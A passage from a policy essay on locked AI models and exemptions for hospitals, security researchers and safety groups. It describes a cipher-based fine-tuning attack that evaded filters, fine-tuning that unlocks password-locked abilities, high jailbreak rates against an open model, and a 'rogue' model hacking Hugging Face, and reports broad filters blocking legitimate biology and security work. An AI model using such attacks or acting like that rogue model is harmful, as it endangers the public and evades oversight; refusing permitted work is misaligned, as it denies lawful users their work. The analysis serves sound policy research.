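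An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Even a highly skilled tester who works alone can't meet these conditions. A firm approved for its own security work must apply again to cover work for its clients. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

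Both companies' programmes have grown quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest security models, started with about 50 participants. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic promised to prioritise maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in later rounds.

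Users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In 2026, export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable until the US government approved its return to a set of American organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, the versions with relaxed safeguards went only to organisations that the government had approved.

### Verified access for biology

The biology programmes are newer and more restrictive. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology filter that passed blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the broad filter let the company release the model while it worked on a more precise one. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would continue to block professional queries about biology and drug development, which left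 researchers in those fields with the less capable Opus models. Life scientists can now apply for fewer restrictions through their own verification programme.

OpenAI has two access routes for biology, both for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models and expressly lists clinical and public-health work among the approved uses. The infectious-disease laboratory could apply if the hospital accepts the terms. It would have to name someone to watch for misuse by insiders, report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and cover certain costs if someone used its access in breach of the terms.

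The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for "frontier biological work", each with its own safeguards. Companies and institutions apply under a business agreement. University laboratories in the United States that have no enterprise agreement can use a separate academic plan, but it doesn't let them connect the model to their own software through the API. University laboratories outside the United States would need an institutional agreement.

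### Monitoring, appeals and complaints

Verified access depends on the provider monitoring users after admitting them. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, and its staff review requests that automated systems flag. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. Some of them might well have passed a check of their qualifications. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and objects that no law required Anthropic to act. If the scientists had been running downloaded weights, Anthropic could not have monitored them or blocked their access.

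Honest users have few ways to challenge a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. It may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In an email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for approved users who think a filter has blocked them by mistake, but said that some work, such as developing ransomware, is prohibited for everyone. OpenAI tells applicants for GPT-Rosalind to follow the instructions in their decision notice or contact customer support. Neither company's published procedure includes an appeal to anyone outside the company.

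The complaints mostly concern who gets access. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives defenders a head start, but points out that large companies rely on open-source projects whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. Those maintainers can apply for the lower tiers, but they get weaker tools and will have to deal with the flaws that other people find with the stronger ones. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's process to the checks banks run on customers, and wonders whether its purpose is safety or protection from lawsuits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

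The process can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's filters in the morning and had an application approved within three hours. The newsletter says the block was right. It also suggests that Anthropic may look for published work tied to a particular organisation, which would favour people who are already well known.

### Hosted fine-tuning

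A less restricted model may still need training to interpret one hospital's abbreviations. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains a model on the user's data and keeps the weights. The provider can start from an unlocked version that it would never release, and screen both the training data and the finished model.

Those checks are far from reliable. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4. They taught the model a cipher using harmless text, then trained it on harmful questions and answers written in the cipher, which the filters couldn't decode. The resulting model behaved normally in plain English, so it passed safety tests, but it complied with 99% of harmful requests in the cipher. A provider could stop this version of the attack by refusing data it can't read, but codes hidden in ordinary-looking sentences would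 be hard to rule out.

Hosted fine-tuning is therefore safer when the provider verifies the customer. An attacker who has to show a passport and faces a ban has fewer chances to experiment. If an attack still succeeds, the provider can delete the adapted model.

In return, the user gives up a good deal of control. Patient records must leave the hospital unless the provider can run the training in a computing environment the hospital controls. The provider can also retire the model. OpenAI, for example, will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, and a hospital in that position would have to adapt and validate a replacement. Some services, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, avoid this problem by training open-weight models on their own computers and letting users download the resulting weights. That is reasonable for a model anyone can already download, but if the model has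 a safeguard to protect, releasing the weights would defeat the purpose of keeping the training with the provider.

### Selective unlocking

Suppose the developer could train a model so that all its information about dangerous pathogens was stored in one removable part. The developer could publish the model without that part and give the part to approved laboratories, which would then have the complete model on their own computers.

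The knowledge has to be absent from the public file, because locking it behind a password doesn't work. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password.

Ordinary training spreads knowledge through the weights, because every document can change all of them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes preventing this by blocking part of the gradient during training, depending on each document's topic, so that restricted documents mainly update weights the developer has set aside for them.

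Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Write θ_R for the reserved weights and θ_G for all the others. Training then works as follows:

1. The developer labels documents as general or restricted where it can, and leaves uncertain ones unlabelled.
2. For a general document, the program sets θ_R to zero while it runs the model, and updates only θ_G. The model thereby learns to work without the reserved part.
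3. For a restricted document, the program runs the whole model but updates only θ_R.
4. For an unlabelled document, it runs and updates everything.
5. After training, the developer sets θ_R to zero in the public version. An approved user would receive the missing values.

Gradient routing handles missed documents better than filtering does. When a filter misses a document about a dangerous virus, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the model already handles that subject, so it tends to absorb much of what the missed document teaches. In the 2024 paper, the researchers used children's stories about forests as a stand-in for dangerous material. When they labelled only some of those stories, removing the reserved part worked better than filtering out the labelled ones.

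Shilov and colleagues tested their version by confining biology knowledge to certain weights in a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. With imperfect labels, it removed more biology knowledge for a given loss of other knowledge than either filtering or the original method. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the biology knowledge as with RMU, the unlearning method that failed badly in earlier tests. Because RMU can be undone in so few steps, seven times as many is still not many, and the model was tiny by current standards. In a separate experiment with two languages, less of the restricted knowledge spread to the other weights as the models got larger, which is encouraging.

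*FlexOlmo* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes removable modules in a model of a more useful size, 37 billion weights. Different data owners train separate modules to work with a shared public one, and anyone running the model can include or leave out each module. Adding them improved performance over the public module alone by an average of 41%. The experiment shows that modules can be added and removed without retraining the whole model. But its purpose was to let owners withdraw their data, not to keep weapons knowledge from attackers, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to teach the model a missing subject.

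*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) links these techniques to exemptions. It proposes that providers sort sensitive outputs into categories and give verified users access to the ones they need, with gradient routing as one way to do the sorting. With k removable parts, a developer could make 2ᵏ versions of a model from a single training run, so five parts would give 32. A malware analyst, for example, could receive a version without the virology knowledge.

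Selective unlocking limits what an approved user can leak, but does not make leaking harder. The reserved part is smaller than the full model, so it is easier to copy, and once it is public, anyone with the open model can combine the two. The developer could keep the reserved part on its own servers, but then the laboratory would again have to send its records to the developer.

The developer also has to choose the boundaries between parts before training, when it doesn't know who will ask for access. A laboratory that identifies anthrax and someone who wants to grow it need overlapping knowledge. If one part holds all of that knowledge, the developer must give the laboratory either far more than it needs or nothing.

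### State licences for people and premises

Governments already license research with materials that are both useful and dangerous. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with certain pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. Organisations must register, name a responsible official, keep records, admit inspectors and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and approvals last up to three years. Between 200 and 250 organisations have been registered in recent years.

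A similar licence for unlocked weights would cover named people and particular computers. Inspectors could check that the machines had no direct internet connection and that a second person approved any transfer out. They might also limit how fast data can leave. A 27-billion-weight model takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so with outgoing traffic capped at one gigabyte a day, stealing it over the network would take nearly two months. A 40-megabyte add-on would still get out within the first hour. The cap also wouldn't stop someone from copying the weights to a memory stick, so the physical security of the premises matters too.

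Models are more like pathogens than controlled drugs. An inspector can detect missing drugs by weighing the stock. Bacteria grow, so a scientist could take a sample without leaving an obvious gap, and copying a file leaves no gap at all. Licensing also can't guarantee that insiders are trustworthy. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist with authorised access at an army laboratory. He died before any trial. The government tightened its rules in the years after the attacks.

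In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the effect of the tighter rules by counting publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the changes. The field grew, and research didn't become concentrated in a few large institutions, although some had feared it would. But each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers, which they describe as a two- to fivefold increase in cost. Some of that increase is probably due to the sudden rise in biodefence money after 2001, since a field that expands quickly may spend a lot on buildings before it publishes anything.

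Drug research provides clearer evidence of delay. An American scientist who wants to study a drug in Schedule I, the most restricted category, needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and approval of the research plan. Nora Volkow, the longtime director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. In Britain, David Nutt's group at Imperial College London took more than two and a half years to get from a grant to the first patient in its trial of psilocybin for depression, although licensing was only one of several causes. If exemptions for language models took as long, a model could be obsolete before researchers received permission to work on it.

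Congress has since made this licensing faster. Under a 2025 law, scientists already registered to research tightly controlled drugs can start certain government-funded or FDA-authorised projects 30 days after notifying the DEA. If a scientist isn't registered, the agency has 45 days to approve the application or begin contesting it. The government still checks the person and the premises, but it no longer repeats the whole review for each project.

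The pathogen rules also have an exception that would suit the hospital laboratory. A clinical laboratory that finds a listed organism in a patient's sample doesn't need to be registered, as long as it secures the organism, reports it and generally transfers or destroys it within seven days. Regulators recognised that hospitals can't choose which infections their patients bring in. A licensing scheme for models could likewise exempt a diagnostic model that identifies organisms but has never learned how to grow or modify them.

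### Who is left out

A hospital laboratory needs a model trained on its own records, an independent security researcher needs one that will help write exploits, and a university safety group needs a model's weights so it can test safeguards by attacking them.

| Mechanism | Hospital laboratory | Independent security researcher | University safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by purpose | Works only while locks are weak | Works only while locks are weak | Can attack the lock, but has no unlocked copy for comparison |
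| Verified access | Qualifies, but can't train the model | Lower tiers only | Can test answers, not weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Good fit if records may leave | Exploit data may fail the screening | Can study the service, not the model's insides |
| Selective unlocking | Best fit, if the boundaries suit it | Unlikely to be trusted with the file | Good fit, with locked and unlocked copies |
| State licence | Could qualify, slowly | No suitable premises | Could qualify, perhaps after the grant ends |

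The hospital does reasonably well because it has a legal identity, a security department and a purpose that providers already list as acceptable. Its main difficulty is that existing mechanisms keep the model on someone else's computers, and the one that would put the right model on the hospital's own computers is still experimental. A small clinic without a security department would do much worse.

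The safety group can pass most institutional checks, but the programmes' security tiers are for people who defend or test computer systems, and their biology tiers are for biologists. Neither is meant for measuring whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, and hosted access wouldn't let the group run that experiment. The group can keep working on open-weight models as long as their safeguards are weak. If those safeguards become strong, it will need developers to supply matched locked and unlocked copies, at least of smaller models whose leak would do little harm.

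Independent researchers are left out most often. Permission by purpose is the only mechanism that treats them like everyone else, but it fails when tamper resistance works. The other mechanisms all impose requirements based on belonging to an organisation rather than on skill or honesty. An established institution could sponsor independent researchers and supervise their work on its own computers, much as universities may now let outside scholars use their text collections without receiving copies. Current terms don't allow for this. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team named in its application, and OpenAI forbids organisations to share Daybreak access with third parties.

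## Weighing safety against adaptation

Any way of giving a hospital an unlocked model creates some risk that the model will reach people who would misuse it. Right-to-repair campaigners have an argument for accepting that risk, and people who fear catastrophic misuse have an argument for refusing it. Neither group had a hospital's language model in mind, so both arguments need some adjustment to apply to one.

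### The argument from repair

Applied to AI, the argument from repair goes like this:

1. People may modify what they lawfully hold.
2. Makers who said their locks were for safety have often locked much more than safety required.
3. Lawful users should therefore be able to adapt a locked model unless its developer shows a specific danger.

The second premise applies fairly well to AI, even though the repair disputes are a skewed sample. AI developers have also locked more than the dangerous function, such as when the safeguard blocked nearly every question about rare diseases.

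The closest the AI industry has come to this argument is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published in July and signed by more than 270 companies and organisations by early August. The signatories want customers to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on a single provider. They opposed limits on releasing weights but didn't ask developers to leave tamper resistance out of the models they release. However, customers who can download a model but can't train it further have little of the control the signatories want for them.

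The argument also depends on an unstated premise that a bad modification to a model does no more harm than a bad repair to a tractor. Tractors and models differ most in how much harm such mistakes can do.

### How a model differs from a tractor

A farmer who buys a tractor owns it, but someone who downloads a model gets a copy of a file and a licence. The difference hardly matters under a permissive licence, which lets the user change the file anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that gpt-oss has such a licence. The difference could matter under a stricter licence. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a software customer was only a licensee because the company had kept title to the copy and restricted its transfer and use. Most people who download a model have also paid nothing for it, so they can't complain that tamper resistance takes back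 part of what they bought. A hospital that has spent a year testing a model on its own records does have something to lose. But even ownership doesn't include the right to make every change, since the owner of a diesel truck may not remove its emission controls.

The reason is that truck exhaust harms other people, while someone who fits a bad phone battery mostly endangers their own household. A misused model resembles the truck because its victims are usually strangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The law on trucks is instructive because it allows temporary changes for repair but forbids the polluting result. Regulators would find it much harder to permit changes to models and punish only the misuse, because a model on a private computer has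 no number plate or exhaust pipe for an inspector to check.

An owner can usually fix a badly modified machine, and a hospital can delete a badly modified model if no copy has left the hospital. Once someone publishes a copy, nobody can recall it. Microsoft and the other signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Finally, each repair serves one machine. Software for removing emission controls can also spread as a file, but somebody has to install it truck by truck, and each truck adds only its own pollution. One unlocked model serves everyone who can run it. Cost limits that group for the largest models, but not for small ones. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert makes a rough guess that a model with 8 trillion weights would need about 100 high-end graphics processors,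 at some $10,000 a day. A criminal group could pay that for a week, but a teenager acting alone could not.

The right-to-repair argument holds for a model that could do little harm to strangers even without its safeguards. The developer of such a model should have to justify locking it, just as Deere should have to justify locking its tractors. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because three of the facts that make repair tolerable don't hold there.

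### The argument from irreversible release

People on the other side start from the worst case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of their argument in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* in July 2026. He worries that attackers may have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using common materials. Defenders would need years to respond even in the best case, as they did during the emergency vaccine programme of 2020. If that is right, and nobody can recall the weights, a small chance of disaster could outweigh a great deal of ordinary benefit.

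Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good".

A developer can't take back a model after releasing it, which is a reason to wait apart from the size of the possible harm. Waiting keeps the choice open, but this is useful only if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime, such as whether the model really helps with weapons. Delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient whose infection a better model could have helped identify.

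The irreversibility argument also applies more strongly to public release than to exemptions. A developer that publishes an unlocked model cannot recall it. If the developer gives the model to one laboratory instead, it loses control only if the laboratory leaks it. People who cite irreversibility against every exemption treat a possible leak as certain.

### Marginal risk

The most common reply to the argument from catastrophe is that attackers already have what they need. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, which is how much releasing them raises or lowers a given risk compared with what closed models and other technologies already make possible. If a chemistry student could get the same answers from a library or from last month's model, withholding this month's model does not protect anyone.

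OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Other leading open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. On that test, the release added little to what anyone could already download. But the scores could also mean that several developers had reached a dangerous level of capability at about the same time.

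In computer security, alternatives become available quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Its US counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February.

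In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities was available about five months later, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. During those months, the selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A delay that lets defenders find that many flaws is worth having, although Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the spread of open models has settled the debate over Mythos.

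Commey turns this reasoning into a formula. Suppose a group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so by then a release gives that group, on average, an extra

ΔC = q · e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release adds 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, who were less likely to have found a substitute. But casual attackers, who wouldn't have looked for one, gain nearly 100%. Restricting a model therefore does most to hold back amateurs, and may hold back defenders more than professional criminals.

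Marginal risk is a flawed rule for regulators because the baseline keeps moving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up. If each release raised a risk by 2% over the previous level, twenty releases would raise it by 49%, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date. Comparisons made at release can also miss later harm, because people may fine-tune the model in ways nobody tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore proposes conditions that would trigger a new comparison after release. It also says that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against the alternatives. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add to the risk from closed ones.

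By the same reasoning, even perfect tamper resistance in one model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable model without it. Amodei accepts a similar point about safety tests, which he thinks would have to be global and include China.

### Did the feared harm happen?

The spread of cyber abilities in 2026 partly tests both arguments. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of a change. In October, there was a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed at the end of the month by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

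In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which companies learn to maintain software differently. He also describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page, so finding the flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

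So far, this evidence counts against the most alarming predictions about cyberattacks. The disclosures are ambiguous, because a reported flaw can be fixed. We can infer little from this about biology, where nobody can send out a patch. Lambert himself conceded in April that releasing a model might become morally doubtful above some level of ability.

### Locks that stop only honest users

A safeguard makes things worse if attackers can remove it but lawful users feel bound to respect it. TamperBench's results suggest that trained refusals nearly fit this description.

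Safeguards can hinder defenders, as they did in July 2026 when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), the company said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict security work. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported that Hugging Face had first tried a commercial model and run into its safeguards. The company then used GLM-5.2, whose safeguards, CAISI found, permit help with writing exploits. If GLM-5.2's developer had blocked that help in a way users could not undo, Hugging Face would have needed another model in the middle of the attack.

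Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions generally hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. The paper adds that skilled teams can already break into almost any organisation they choose, so AI adds less to what they can do, and that attackers have reason to avoid hosted models, where somebody is watching. These points are plausible for large technology companies but less so for a small-town hospital, which may not install a fix until months after its release. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects that a system that has stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls that overstated.

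Even a removable safeguard can be worthwhile, though. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers strip it off at no cost, but it still deters some casual misuse. If nothing else differs between the two versions of a model, the safeguard is worth having when

δ · m > β · f · d.

On the left, m is the yearly harm from casual misuse and δ is the share of that harm the safeguard deters. On the right, d is the defenders' capability, β is the harm each unit of capability prevents, and f is the share of capability they lose to friction. A refusal passes easily if it deters a few impulsive people and inconveniences nobody else, but it can fail if it stops a security team during a break-in.

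Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with removable safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These are shares of invented cases, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey allowed. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Each policy is best under some plausible assumptions, so nobody can choose between them on principle alone.

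### Power

A developer that decides what a model may learn has power over everyone who depends on that model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026) warns that restricted releases and heavy safeguards could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, while drawing money and attention away from repairing weak computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others allege regulatory capture, in which safety rules would mainly protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's security concerns credible, but expects limits on access to favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

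Amodei has answered that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and that he doesn't want one. His opponents have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and several signatories of the July letter rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI, which Axios had grouped with Anthropic as an opponent of open models, was listed as a signatory by 3 August. Motives are as hard to judge here as they were with tractors, and the scope of the lock is again a better guide. A lock that covers only the enhancement of dangerous viruses gives its developer very little commercial power. If the lock makes all further training fail, customers have to buy fine-tuning from the developer, and the safety case would need to be far stronger.

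A lock in published weights also lasts as long as the file does. If the developer set the restrictions wrongly, or goes out of business, nobody else can easily change them. Irreversibility, which people usually cite as a reason for caution about releasing weights, is therefore also a reason for caution about locking them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the considerations fit together and are not an estimate for any real model.

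Suppose a lock costs lawful users $1.0 million a year in abandoned projects, extra work and poorer results. Suppose also that people make 50 serious attempts a year to misuse the model, and that each success does $10 million of harm. Without the lock, 1.0% of attempts succeed. With it, 0.4% do. The lock then saves

S = 50 × $10m × (0.010 − 0.004) = $3.0m a year.

The lock provides $3.0 million of protection and costs lawful users $1.0 million, so it is worth having. An exemption might still improve on it. For example, an exemption could restore 80% of what lawful users lose but carry a 0.1 chance of leaking the unlocked model, after which the lock would protect no one. This exemption gains 0.8 × $1.0m = $0.8m and has an expected cost of 0.1 × $3.0m = $0.3m. It would break even at a leak probability of 0.8 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.27.

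If the lock cuts the success rate only to 0.9%, it saves $0.5 million a year and isn't worth having by itself. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Harm from misuse | Loss to lawful users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Strong lock | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Strong lock with exemption | 2.30 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| Weak lock | 4.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
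| Weak lock with exemption | 4.55 | 0.20 | 4.75 |

In the last row, the exemption makes even the weak lock better than no lock. But the advantage is only $0.25 million, and the table leaves out the cost of checking applicants, which could easily cancel it out.

A lock can end up in the weak rows because attackers may be able to remove it or use another model that is nearly as good. A developer that tests only its own lock will not find out whether attackers have such an alternative.

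### What the sum hides

The calculation assumes that a leak removes only one year of protection, but a leak is permanent. Suppose the lock would otherwise stay useful for five years, and the chance of a leak is 0.1 each year. If protection is counted as lost from the start of the year in which a leak happens, the exemption removes about 1.3 years of protection on average, worth $3.9 million, while lawful users gain $4.0 million over the five years. The exemption, which looked clearly worthwhile before, now barely breaks even, and the highest acceptable leak probability falls from 0.27 a year to just over 0.10.

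This correction matters much less in a field where open models catch up within months. Once an equally capable unlocked model is available, a leak does little further damage, and the exemption adds little benefit because lawful users can switch to the other model.

Extreme harms can outweigh everything else in the sum. The strong lock prevents 0.3 successful attempts a year. Suppose each success also had a small chance of starting a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. If that chance were one in 10,000, the lock would save another $30 million a year, and the exemption's expected cost would rise to $3.3 million, four times its benefit. If the chance were one in a million, the lock would save only another $0.3 million, and the exemption would still be a good idea. In the one-year sum, the answer changes at about one in 60,000, but nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten or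 tell which side of that threshold it falls on. Commey avoids the problem by assuming a cost for a catastrophe, so the model can't be used to estimate that cost.

The estimate also omits rare, large benefits. A laboratory that could adapt its model might notice an outbreak two weeks earlier, which in some years could be worth far more than $1 million. Analysts who include a possible catastrophe on one side of the estimate should also ask whether the work that tamper resistance blocks might have prevented one.

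The totals also don't show who benefits and who is harmed. The exemption benefits a few laboratories and their patients, while a leak harms people who never heard of it and can't be compensated if nobody traces the attack. Measuring the loss to lawful users in dollars can also understate it. A clinic in a poor country that can't adapt a model may lose only a few thousand dollars of billable work, yet have no specialist who could do the job instead. A regulator might reasonably accept a worse total to protect clinics like this one or the people a leak would harm, as long as it admits to doing so.

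### Who must prove what

When nobody has the numbers needed to weigh safety against adaptation, the outcome depends on who has to supply them. Microsoft and its fellow signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", so anyone who wants a restriction would have to show harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on "demonstrated safety", which would require anyone releasing a model to show that it is safe.

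Waiting for demonstrated harm may be acceptable for tractors and scanners, but it works badly for rare disasters. If a type of model had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one, and the clean record would reassure people. If regulators demanded proof of safety instead, a strict one could withhold approval indefinitely, because no set of tests covers every attack. Amodei would rather use pre-release tests to determine whether open models add to the risk than let either side assume the answer. That is sensible, although tests measure what a model can do much better than how often people will misuse it.

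It would be fairer to make each side prove what it can know. Before refusing an exemption, a developer should have to show whether its model has a specific dangerous ability, how much that ability adds to what people can already download, how much the lock reduces it against a stated attack, and whether a narrower lock would work as well. The user should have to show what the work is, why a locked model or an available alternative won't do, and how secure the computers are.

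Some gaps in the evidence will remain, and in those cases the default should depend on the worst harm that informed people consider plausible. If that harm is limited and reversible, the user should get the benefit of the doubt, as repairers do, but if it could include mass deaths, the developer should get it. A virologist who wants a model unlocked for work on dangerous viruses would therefore have to meet a high standard, even if she is almost certainly honest. The infectious-disease laboratory should face a lower standard, and the model's developer would have to explain how a model that names the organism in a culture report gives anyone more help than a microbiology textbook does.

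## Who should decide

Even if the laboratory and the developer each prove what they can, someone still has to choose between them. At present the developer usually does. Handing the whole job to somebody else would not be much of an improvement, because it consists of four decisions that call for different knowledge and come up at different times:

1. Which behaviours to lock. Before release, someone decides that a model shouldn't help make a virus more infectious, and how much nearby biology the lock will cover.
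2. Who counts as a legitimate user. Someone checks that the laboratory is what it claims to be and needs what it asks for.
3. What happens on appeal. If the answer is no, someone may have the power to change it.
4. Who answers for harm after a modification. If the laboratory's unlocked model leaks and an attacker uses it, the victims will want to know whether they can hold anyone but the attacker responsible.

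Deciding what to lock affects everyone who downloads the model, and it can reasonably take months of testing. Decisions about which users to approve may be needed thousands of times a year, and a late answer can be useless. The two kinds of decision also affect each other. The infectious-disease laboratory would never have needed to apply if the developer had locked only weapons work, so a dispute about whether to trust a user may arise because the lock is too broad.

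### What a decider needs

Whoever decides should understand both what the model can do and the applicant's field, and should be independent of the people who profit from the decision. Decisions should come fast enough to matter, which is hard when open models catch up within months. Ordinary applicants, such as a clinic without a lawyer, should be able to apply and get reasons for the decision. A court should be able to review the decision, so that it has to be based on evidence.

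These criteria conflict. The people who know most about a model tend to work for its developer, so they are rarely independent of it, and public comments and lawsuits slow decisions down. Speed is most important for approving users and independence for hearing appeals.

### The developer

A developer can examine its own training data, test a narrower form of tamper resistance and answer an application for an exemption within days. It also has a reason to be careful, because it suffers if a user it approved causes a disaster.

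A developer can be too careful, because a misused model attracts news coverage while a hospital project that never starts goes unnoticed. Commercial interests can also distort its decision, since a developer that sells hosted fine-tuning may gain when customers can't adapt a model themselves. A safety researcher who wants to show that a safeguard fails has to ask for access from the company she may embarrass. If it refuses, she generally has no outside body to appeal to, and a court can seldom help because the company usually has no legal duty to supply her with a model.

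Developers are therefore well placed to build tamper resistance into their models and to make initial decisions on exemption requests. The objections to their role are mostly about letting them make the final ones.

### The Copyright Office

For about 25 years, the U.S. Copyright Office has advised on who may break digital locks, through a process open to anyone. The law professor Blake Reid is one of its defenders. In *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking* (2024), he considers the scrutiny of petitions too strict but approves of the court decision that upheld the medical-repair exemption.

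The Office would still be a poor judge of AI safeguards, and the officials responsible for the rulemaking have come close to admitting it. When the Librarian of Congress issued the 2024 exemptions, she called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies". Writing for the NTIA in *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, Zambrano Ramos (2024) welcomed that statement and joined her call for other parts of the government to get involved.

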